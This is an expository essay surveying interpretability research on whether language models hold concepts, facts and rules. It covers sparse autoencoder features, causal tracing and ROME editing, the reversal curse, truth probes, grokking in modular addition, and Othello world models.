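To test directly whether Claude uses the Golden Gate feature in a task, researchers could ask it which orange bridge spans the entrance to San Francisco Bay, set the feature to zero, and see whether the right answer becomes less likely. Answers about the Brooklyn Bridge should stay the same. Templeton and colleagues describe such experiments, called ablations, but on other features. The Golden Gate feature does well on information and influence, but does well on specificity only when it is strongly active. It has passed a small test of its range, and their study reports no result on its use in a task.

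### Whether the model uses the information

In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed that models can encode grammatical properties that don't help with the task they were trained on. Probes could detect some properties well above chance even when the researchers had distributed them in the training data as random noise. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes forming a representation from using it, and notes that probing alone cannot show that a model uses one.

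Strong activity doesn't show that the model is using a feature either. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this lowered the score for "Sacramento" compared with "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Yet the Lakers feature was the 70th most active in the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

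When the researchers asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. We should expect this if the model uses each piece of information only where it is relevant. Templeton and colleagues admit that they somewhat cherry-picked the example. With some other prompts, they could learn little about the intermediate steps from the important features.

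A feature for addition in computer code is closer to a concept than a feature for a bridge or a basketball player is. It responds to the name of a function that adds two numbers but not to one that multiplies them. It also responds to a function that calls another function to do the adding, so it isn't just responding to a nearby plus sign. Templeton and colleagues artificially activated the feature while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. The feature was also among the ten with the largest estimated effects when Claude worked out the result of code that involved addition.

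This feature has some support on every test in the series, although the researchers illustrated its range with examples rather than measuring it. The estimate of its effect is also approximate. In the other case studies, the same kind of estimate had a correlation of 0.8 with the actual effect of turning features off.

Even a successful ablation can mislead if it removes more than the researchers intended. Harding considers the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", where BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If researchers removed the information about which nouns are singular or plural, BERT should give the two verbs about the same probability. But it would probably do the same if they had damaged the information about sentence structure, because BERT needs that information to match the verb to "man" rather than "children".

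Harding therefore requires an ablation to remove information about one property while leaving the rest unchanged. To check the removal, we can measure how uncertain a probe's predictions are before and after the change. If *g* is a probe and *a* is the change, the uncertainty H must rise:

H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*))

This must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly read the activations in a similar way to later layers. In practice, no one can list all such probes, and Harding leaves open exactly which ones should count. Researchers can still make an ablation more convincing by showing that the model stays as accurate as before on tasks that don't need the property.

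### How reliable the features are

A model may have a concept even if an autoencoder has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even with the largest autoencoder. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimate that an autoencoder would need about a billion working features to have one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. The model may also represent a borough through a combination of more general features.

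The size of the autoencoder also affects how finely it divides concepts. A feature for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two features in the next and eleven in the largest. Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be one correct division, since biologists usefully study the same animal as cells, organs or a whole organism. That is reasonable if we want to predict or control a model, but a claim that a model has a single representation of San Francisco should not depend on which autoencoder we trained.

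The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data but started them from different random weights. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of them. A feature that appears in one training run but not the next may still reflect something in the model, but researchers should check that it recurs before treating it as the model's own concept.

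A feature can also miss some examples of its concept. David Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that a feature for words beginning with a certain letter might respond to most such words but fail on a few, because narrower features for those particular words carried the first-letter information instead. This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature represents both a word and its first letter than when two features are active. A list of a feature's strongest examples can therefore contain only correct words even when the feature misses obvious cases, which is a good reason to start from the concept and look for failures.

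In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. A linear probe on the ordinary activations was nearly perfect. A probe limited to one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with around 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research, though it didn't call them useless.

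This seems to conflict with the Anthropic study, where probes did worse than features. In several cases, Templeton and colleagues built probes by taking the activations for a few examples with a concept and subtracting those for a few examples without it. They couldn't interpret the directions, and in most cases couldn't steer with them as expected. But they stress that this result concerns probes built from very few examples. DeepMind's probes had a proper training set. Probes seem to be the better tool when we know the concept and have plenty of labelled cases, and autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

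DeepMind found a direction in the activations that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but no single autoencoder feature matched it. The model may combine many narrower concepts of harm, or the autoencoder may have split up or lost a concept the model has, and we can't determine which from detection accuracy.

Results from 2026 don't support a general verdict on whether features are reliable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* concludes that whether concepts are represented as directions may depend on the model, layer, concept and data, so a claim about a feature needs to specify all four. For example, a haiku direction found in a model's middle layer using English poems might not exist in another layer, or might not work for Japanese haikus.

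### When a flexible method can find anything

We might be able to solve these problems by allowing patterns more complicated than directions. Causal abstraction is a general framework for doing this. Researchers write down an algorithm that the model might follow and look for a map between the algorithm's variables and the model's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the activations, and check whether the algorithm and the model produce the same output.

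Most researchers use linear maps, although the framework doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. In an experiment, they obtained a perfect match for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The map supplied the structure that researchers would want to attribute to the model.

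This problem is more serious than the one with powerful probes, because causal abstraction includes interventions. Correctly predicting a model's output after changing its activations is normally our best evidence that the model uses a representation. Sutter and colleagues show that this evidence can be worthless if the method for translating between concepts and activations is flexible enough.

Allowing only linear maps prevents the trick, but it assumes that models encode concepts linearly, which may not always be true. Without that restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit. It helps to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, for the same reason that Hewitt and Liang gave their probes random labels. If the method finds a haiku concept there too, finding one in the trained model isn't evidence that the model has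 it. But passing this check doesn't settle how complex a map to allow.

### Whether passing every test amounts to having the concept

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who would deny that a simple feature is about anything, even if it passed all five tests and appeared again in newly trained autoencoders. The sceptic argues that to predict text efficiently, a model needs internal quantities that vary with whatever produced the text, so we should expect a correlation with the bridge whether or not the model has anything like our concept of it.

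One reply, which they take from two other philosophers, is that a feature represents something if it helps cause the model's behaviour and the model uses it in a way that explains its success. On that view, passing the test of use is enough, or nearly enough, for representation. The reply won't satisfy someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the world.

Anything that has a concept can also misapply it. Beckmann and Queloz note that Claude misapplies a concept when it claims to be a bridge. But researchers caused this mistake by forcing the bridge feature on, so it isn't good evidence that the model can misrepresent things by itself. Harding's example of "waltzes" suggests a better test, in which researchers would find an ordinary error, show that a feature was active when it shouldn't have been, and correct the answer by turning that feature off.

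Looking inside a model doesn't remove the risk of potemkins either. A feature could respond to every haiku in a collection, ignore every limerick and sonnet, and still respond to poems of 5, 9 and 5 syllables, so researchers should include such near misses in their tests.

Interventions can, however, show whether a model uses the same representation to define a concept and to apply it, which behavioural tests leave open. Researchers could look for a feature that is active both when a model explains what a haiku is and when it judges whether poems are haikus, then remove it during each task. If the model got worse at both tasks but not at unrelated ones, it would probably be relying on one representation for both. If only the explanation got worse, the model would have a way of describing haikus that it doesn't use to recognise them, which would be a likely source of potemkins.

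## What a model's grasp of a fact consists of

To grasp that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a model needs features for towers and cities, and it also has to link this particular tower with Seattle. That link belongs to the second of the three tiers that Beckmann and Queloz distinguish. Completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" doesn't show that the model has made the link, since it could have memorised the phrase. Researchers have looked for better evidence by following a fact through the model's layers and by testing whether the model can use it in other ways.

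### Following a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which finds the activations that carry a fact from the prompt to the answer. They ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations.
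2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of which landmark the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation then continues as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information that the later layers can turn into the answer. Two differences in probability measure this:

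total effect = P_clean(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) show a similar prompt for which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.462, that activation would account for half of the loss.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Meng and colleagues found strong recovery in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected because the model is about to answer, and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single activation at that name token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Most of this effect came from the multi-layer perceptrons, which add stored information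 to a token's vector. Restoring their output at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues therefore suggest that when the model reaches "Needle", the middle perceptron layers recognise the landmark and add its properties, including its city, to that token's vector. Attention in later layers then copies the city to the end of the prompt. A token's vector can't draw on later tokens, so the model retrieves these properties without using the words "is in downtown". The mention of the tower therefore seems to trigger the lookup, rather than one familiar sentence about it.

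### Changing a stored fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite facts in the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is a vector that identifies the subject, and multiplying it by W gives a value *v* that holds the subject's properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute its key *k*\*, search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replace W with:

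Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

The vector Λ is chosen so that Ŵ*k*\* = *v*\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps minimise the edit's effect on other stored facts.

The edits worked well in tests on 7,500 false facts. GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, slightly less than before the edits (78.1%). When the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This claim was false but consistent with the edit, so the change had affected more than a single phrase.

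A successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could state. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. But at layer 6, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

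ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that can't be the only reason tracing explained so little. Across all the editing methods and tasks they tried, including erasing and strengthening facts, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

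They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where information travels when a model recalls a fact, while editing would show where a change is effective. The tracing results are still evidence about recall, but a successful edit doesn't confirm them. More generally, getting the predicted behaviour by changing part of a model may not show where the model stores something.

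### Asking for the fact backwards

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman to travel to space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that this can fail completely in language models. They invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact, always with the name and description in the same order. They then asked new questions in both directions:

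| Order in training | Correct in the same order (%) | Correct in reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is lower partly because reproducing a description word for word is harder than reproducing a name. In reverse, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it hadn't learned even a weak link in that direction. Larger models did no better. Including other facts in both orders didn't help either, although the model could have learned from them that such statements are reversible.

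In the best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. Berglund and colleagues found that it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because they asked the reverse question only about parents GPT-4 had already named, which favours the forward direction, and because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid identifying private individuals. However, Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

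The models can reverse a statement they are reading, so the failure isn't one of logic. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt and asked for it in reverse, GPT-3 was right almost every time, and even its smallest version scored at least 96%. But training on a statement seems to store something the models can use in only one direction.

The way models learn makes this less surprising. When a model trains on the sentence about Barrington, its weights change so that her name predicts her film. Training on that sentence doesn't reward predicting her name from the film, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a model trained only on the forward direction assigns the right answer to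 the reverse question no higher probability than the wrong ones. The lookup that Meng and colleagues describe is another reason to expect the curse, because a store that returns "Seattle" for "Space Needle" needn't return anything useful for "Seattle". They report that changing a fact in both directions takes two separate edits.

Changing how a model is trained can reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem by training models on each text forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.

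But a model that answers both questions may still not answer them from a single stored fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of a fact. On invented celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy from near 0 to 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B. When they never hid the name, so the model never had to predict it from the description, accuracy fell back to 0.

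Coda-Forno and colleagues then found that the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier also couldn't distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from that fact to certain other facts. They conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. The models were small, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a non-linear connection. If they are right, a model could pass the reversal test without grasping that its two answers express one fact, and changing one answer might not change the other.

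More recent models can partly compensate by reasoning before they answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning improved GPT-5's accuracy by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. A model might, for example, go through famous actors and recall each one's mother until it reaches Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It would still be recalling facts in the forward direction, so the gain needn't mean that the stored fact has become reversible. Training data also hides the problem, because developers use enormous collections of text in which most well-known facts appear in both orders.

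People have trouble with reversal too. Most of us recite the alphabet much more slowly backwards than forwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which learning a fact in one direction gives a person no help in recalling it in the other.

### Following a fact's consequences

If the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models edited to change one fact also change the facts that follow from it. The test included only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had the necessary knowledge before the edit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 after edits by ROME and two other methods. The examples assume an edit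 that gives the musician Prince a new brother.

| What the model should get right | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences, such as that Prince is the new brother's sibling | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new brother, such as the profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Facts that lead through Prince, such as the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
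| Facts that shouldn't change, such as who Prince's mother is | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The first example is a reversal, so we should expect a one-directional edit to fail it. Later papers disagree about which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on questions that combine two facts, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging. In these figures, which type is hardest depends on the editing method.

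The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because the models had answered those questions correctly before the edit. In tests by Meng and colleagues, ROME had left similar subjects mostly intact, but here it damaged other facts about the same subject. In a sample of ROME's errors on GPT-2, the model gave the old answer only 27% of the time. More often it gave no answer or wrote something irrelevant. The edits did carry over well to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 86.8% correct in every setting.

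Models did much better when Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. GPT-3 then averaged between 78% and 90% on the three sets of facts, but it still got only 31% to 69% on logical consequences, partly because it often declined to answer. As with reversal, models reason more easily from a fact in the prompt than from one in the weights.

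These results are mainly evidence about editing. Ordinary training presents a fact many times, along with much of what follows from it, whereas ROME changes one matrix to produce one answer. Some of the expected consequences are also debatable. Cohen and colleagues say moving Rome to France should change the language spoken there, but a city can change countries and keep its language. Still, the failures are also some evidence about how models recall facts. If a model worked out Messi's league from his team each time, changing the team would change the league. When it doesn't, the model has probably stored the league separately. People often store related facts separately too, but they can notice a conflict and correct it.

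### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

A model may have a fact and still give a wrong answer. *Inside-Out* (2025), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, defines knowledge by pairing each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. With two correct wordings and three wrong answers there are six pairs, so a model that ranks five correctly has a knowledge score of 5/6.

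"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" measures how well a model knows a fact by how often it scores a correct answer above a wrong one. The paper calculates this twice, first using the probability the model gives to each answer and then using a probe trained on its activations. If the probe ranks the answers better, the paper says the model has hidden knowledge. In three open models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher in relative terms. For some questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model didn't produce a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts.

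The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because researchers train it on labelled answers, so it might learn what kinds of answer tend to be right. It also only has to recognise an answer that someone else supplies. We would say that a person who recognises a name but can't recall it has some knowledge of it but can't use it freely.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* similarly concludes, without relying on a probe, that many errors seem to be failures to find a stored fact. In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning produced the right answer for 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't state directly, compared with about 5% to 15% of facts they hadn't encoded. This gap suggests that reasoning does more than give the models extra chances to guess, which should have helped about equally with both. Reasoning also helped Gemini 3 Pro more with rare facts (20.1 points)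 than with popular ones (11.3 points).

### Whether a model treats a fact as true

A link between the Space Needle and Seattle is not enough to count as a belief that the tower is in Seattle, because the same link could help a model write a novel in which the tower has moved. To look for something closer to belief, researchers train probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. In 2025, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal state found this way resembles a belief.

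The first is accuracy, which means the state should usually match the truth on subjects the model knows about. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that their probes labelled between 71% and 83% of statements correctly on average, depending on the model, when each probe was tested on a topic it hadn't been trained on. That is well above chance but far from perfect, even though many of the statements were simple.

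The second standard is coherence. A state that marks "The Space Needle is in Seattle" as true should mark "The Space Needle is not in Seattle" as false. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on plain statements can fail badly on negated ones, which suggests the probes were detecting something other than truth. The reversal curse raises a related doubt about the models themselves, since someone with coherent beliefs who accepts that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother also accepts that he is her son. People's beliefs sometimes conflict too, so coherence has to be a matter of degree.

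Uniformity, the third standard, requires the same kind of state to mark truth across subjects. If researchers need one direction for geography and another for chemistry, they may have found two subject-specific patterns rather than a general representation of truth. Azaria and Mitchell's test on new topics gives some support for uniformity, but the failures on negation show that a probe that works on a new topic can still fail on a new form of sentence.

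The last standard is use, which requires the model's output to depend on the state. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark provided evidence of this in 2023. They found a direction that separated true from false statements in Llama 2 models, and they could make a model treat false statements as true by shifting its activations along that direction. Directions found by training on statements together with their opposites worked better on new kinds of statement. Their study comes closest to meeting all four standards, although the statements were short and uncontroversial.

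A probe can also pick up an opinion expressed in the text. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed finding truth without labels by searching a model's activations for a property that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many properties other than truth fit this description. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the method could detect what Alice thought instead of what was true.

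### What is true and what someone believes

Models can also confuse what someone believes with what is true when they answer questions. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about knowledge, belief and fact. In one task, a user states a belief, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, and asks whether they hold it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek-R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

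The models did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person. The newer ones scored 95% in that case, compared with 62.6% when the belief was the user's own. So the errors don't show that the models lack the distinction between belief and truth. Developers train models to correct users' mistakes, and a model may correct the false claim instead of answering the question about what the user believes. It would still be failing to apply the distinction, which could matter if a doctor used the model to record what a patient thinks. The study predates the models of 2026, which may do better.

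Looking inside the models could help separate these explanations. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that they could read from a model's activations what different characters in a story believed, and that changing those activations strongly affected the model's answers about the characters. The same method could show whether DeepSeek-R1 represents the user as holding the false belief before it answers no.

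## Whether a model computes by a rule or by many shortcuts

A model can store any number of correct sums without having a rule for addition. Testing a model on new sums will show whether it has only memorised, but a model with enough shortcuts will also get many new sums right. Researchers have to work out how the model gets its answers to tell whether it uses a rule or shortcuts. They have done this most completely for a very small network doing one narrow kind of arithmetic.

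### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 60 plus 70 is 130, which becomes 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

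They found that the trained network treats each number as an angle. If a full turn has 113 steps, each step covers w = 360°/113, or about 3.19°, and the number *a* becomes the angle w*a*. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and because a full turn leads back to the start, the subtraction of 113 happens automatically. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them according to the addition formulas taught in school:

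cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To turn the combined angle into an answer, the network gives every candidate *c* from 0 to 112 a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Here that happens only if *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

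For 60 plus 70, the angles are about 191° and 223°. Their cosines are −0.98 and −0.73, and their sines are −0.19 and −0.68. The first formula gives 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59, and the second gives 0.14 + 0.67 = 0.81. The angle with this cosine and sine is about 54°, which is 17 steps of 3.19°, so the candidate 17 scores 1.

But 18 scores 0.998, which almost ties with 17. The network avoids this problem by using five faster rotations at once, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic angle. If we add up the five scores with equal weight, 17 gets 5 and 18 gets about −2.

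Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions clearly worse, and removing all five reduced the network to guessing. Removing all the other frequencies instead cut the training penalty by 70%, so those had been slightly harmful. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the multi-layer perceptron with formulas of the predicted kind, and accuracy didn't change. These results are much stronger evidence than making Claude talk about a bridge, because the account predicts the numbers inside the network.

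### From memorising to a rule

The network soon got every training sum right, but did badly on new ones until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on new sums then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for a deep, alien understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

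Early in training, the network was in effect a tiny Blockhead, with about 3,800 stored answers. The jump makes it look as if the network then suddenly discovered the rule, but Nanda and colleagues showed that the rule had developed gradually. They examined the network throughout training and measured how well it did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did without them. Training fell into three phases:

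1. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training sums and the key frequencies played no part.
2. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the key frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums. It was coming to rely on the circuit, although it still did badly on new sums.
3. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new sums jumped.

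The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a common training method that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Once the circuit exists, it solves the training sums with smaller weights than the stored answers need, so weight decay gradually removes the stored answers. The networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar. With enough training data, they learned the rule without the delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises.

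A test on new sums after 9,000 training passes would have suggested that the network had only memorised the sums it was trained on, even though most of the circuit was already in place. Poor performance on new cases is therefore weak evidence that a network contains no rule, since another mechanism may be masking the rule's effect.

Networks don't always learn the same rule. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the training settings can lead to a different method of modular addition, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes. But the trigonometric method appears in more than one design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same formulas in an image-generating network that learned the task from pictures.

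*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how easily researchers can mistake a rule for disorder. Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but when researchers looked for the frequencies they knew from addition, they found nearly all of them and no clear pattern. A pattern appears when the numbers are ordered as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, we can multiply them by adding their exponents and looking up the sixth power, which is 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 4 = 8, and 8 − 7 = 1. With the numbers in this order, a few frequencies were enough to describe the network, which had turned multiplication into addition.

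### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and their methods seem less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four open models, including Llama 3 8B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right, and that most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

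Several of these neurons together can find an answer that none of them could find alone. Suppose one neuron boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts numbers from 140 to 160, and a third boosts numbers that end in 8. The only number all three boost is 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics", and they assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

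Researchers tested this by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. We should expect a partial drop if other patterns also support each answer. Switching off neurons for several patterns that applied to a given sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for patterns that didn't apply.

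The patterns also developed differently from the circuit in the small network. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout training, the neurons took on their roles gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. But the researchers started with the first copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, so their results don't show what came before.

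Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that when GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100, they represent each number as a point on a helix, a coil like a spring. The position along the helix gives the number's size. The position around it is a set of angles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The angle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, and the angle that repeats every 2 shows whether the number is even.

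To add 27 and 58 in this way, a model would rotate the ten-hour clock from 7 by 8 hours to reach 5, and the hundred-hour clock from 27 by 58 hours to reach 85. In GPT-J, attention layers copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix. They gave it a sum with the first number changed, then replaced its activations for that number with values calculated from the helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations and 3.09 for a curve of another shape. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the activations,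 so it probably doesn't capture everything the models represent about numbers.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they may partly be describing the same neurons. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be getting its input from the ten-hour clock, and one that responds to a range of answers could be getting its input from the hundred-hour clock. Even in Nanda and colleagues' network, each neuron responds to a repeating pattern in the two numbers. Someone who examined those neurons one by one might list hundreds of heuristics and miss the formula that connects them.

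The studies disagree about whether the neurons follow a single procedure. In the small network, formulas could replace most of the neurons with no loss of accuracy. In GPT-J, formulas for the most important neurons gave roughly 75% of the real neurons' performance, so other mechanisms may also be involved. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and they accept that the clock method may be one of several. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, although it describes the schoolbook method when asked.

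GPT-J's mistakes could help show whether it adds with a clock or with many heuristics. It got 19.5% of the sums wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a precise clock but not with a blurred one. A blurred ten-hour clock would tend to give answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit, while faulty heuristics would produce clusters of errors around particular numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B had plenty of relevant heuristics for the sums it got wrong, but that the right answer got slightly less support from them than it got for the sums the model answered correctly. Either a blurred clock or faulty heuristics could explain this.

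### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore records where the discs are but not their current colours, and anyone working out which moves are legal has to keep track of the colours.

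Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It couldn't have memorised the possible games because there are far too many. Probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to match the new position. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work if they label each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white.

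The network evidently represents something like a board, but it may not update that representation by a general rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 analysis concluding that an Othello network also relies on a collection of heuristics. They then tested whether such networks use their representation of the board when they learn something new.

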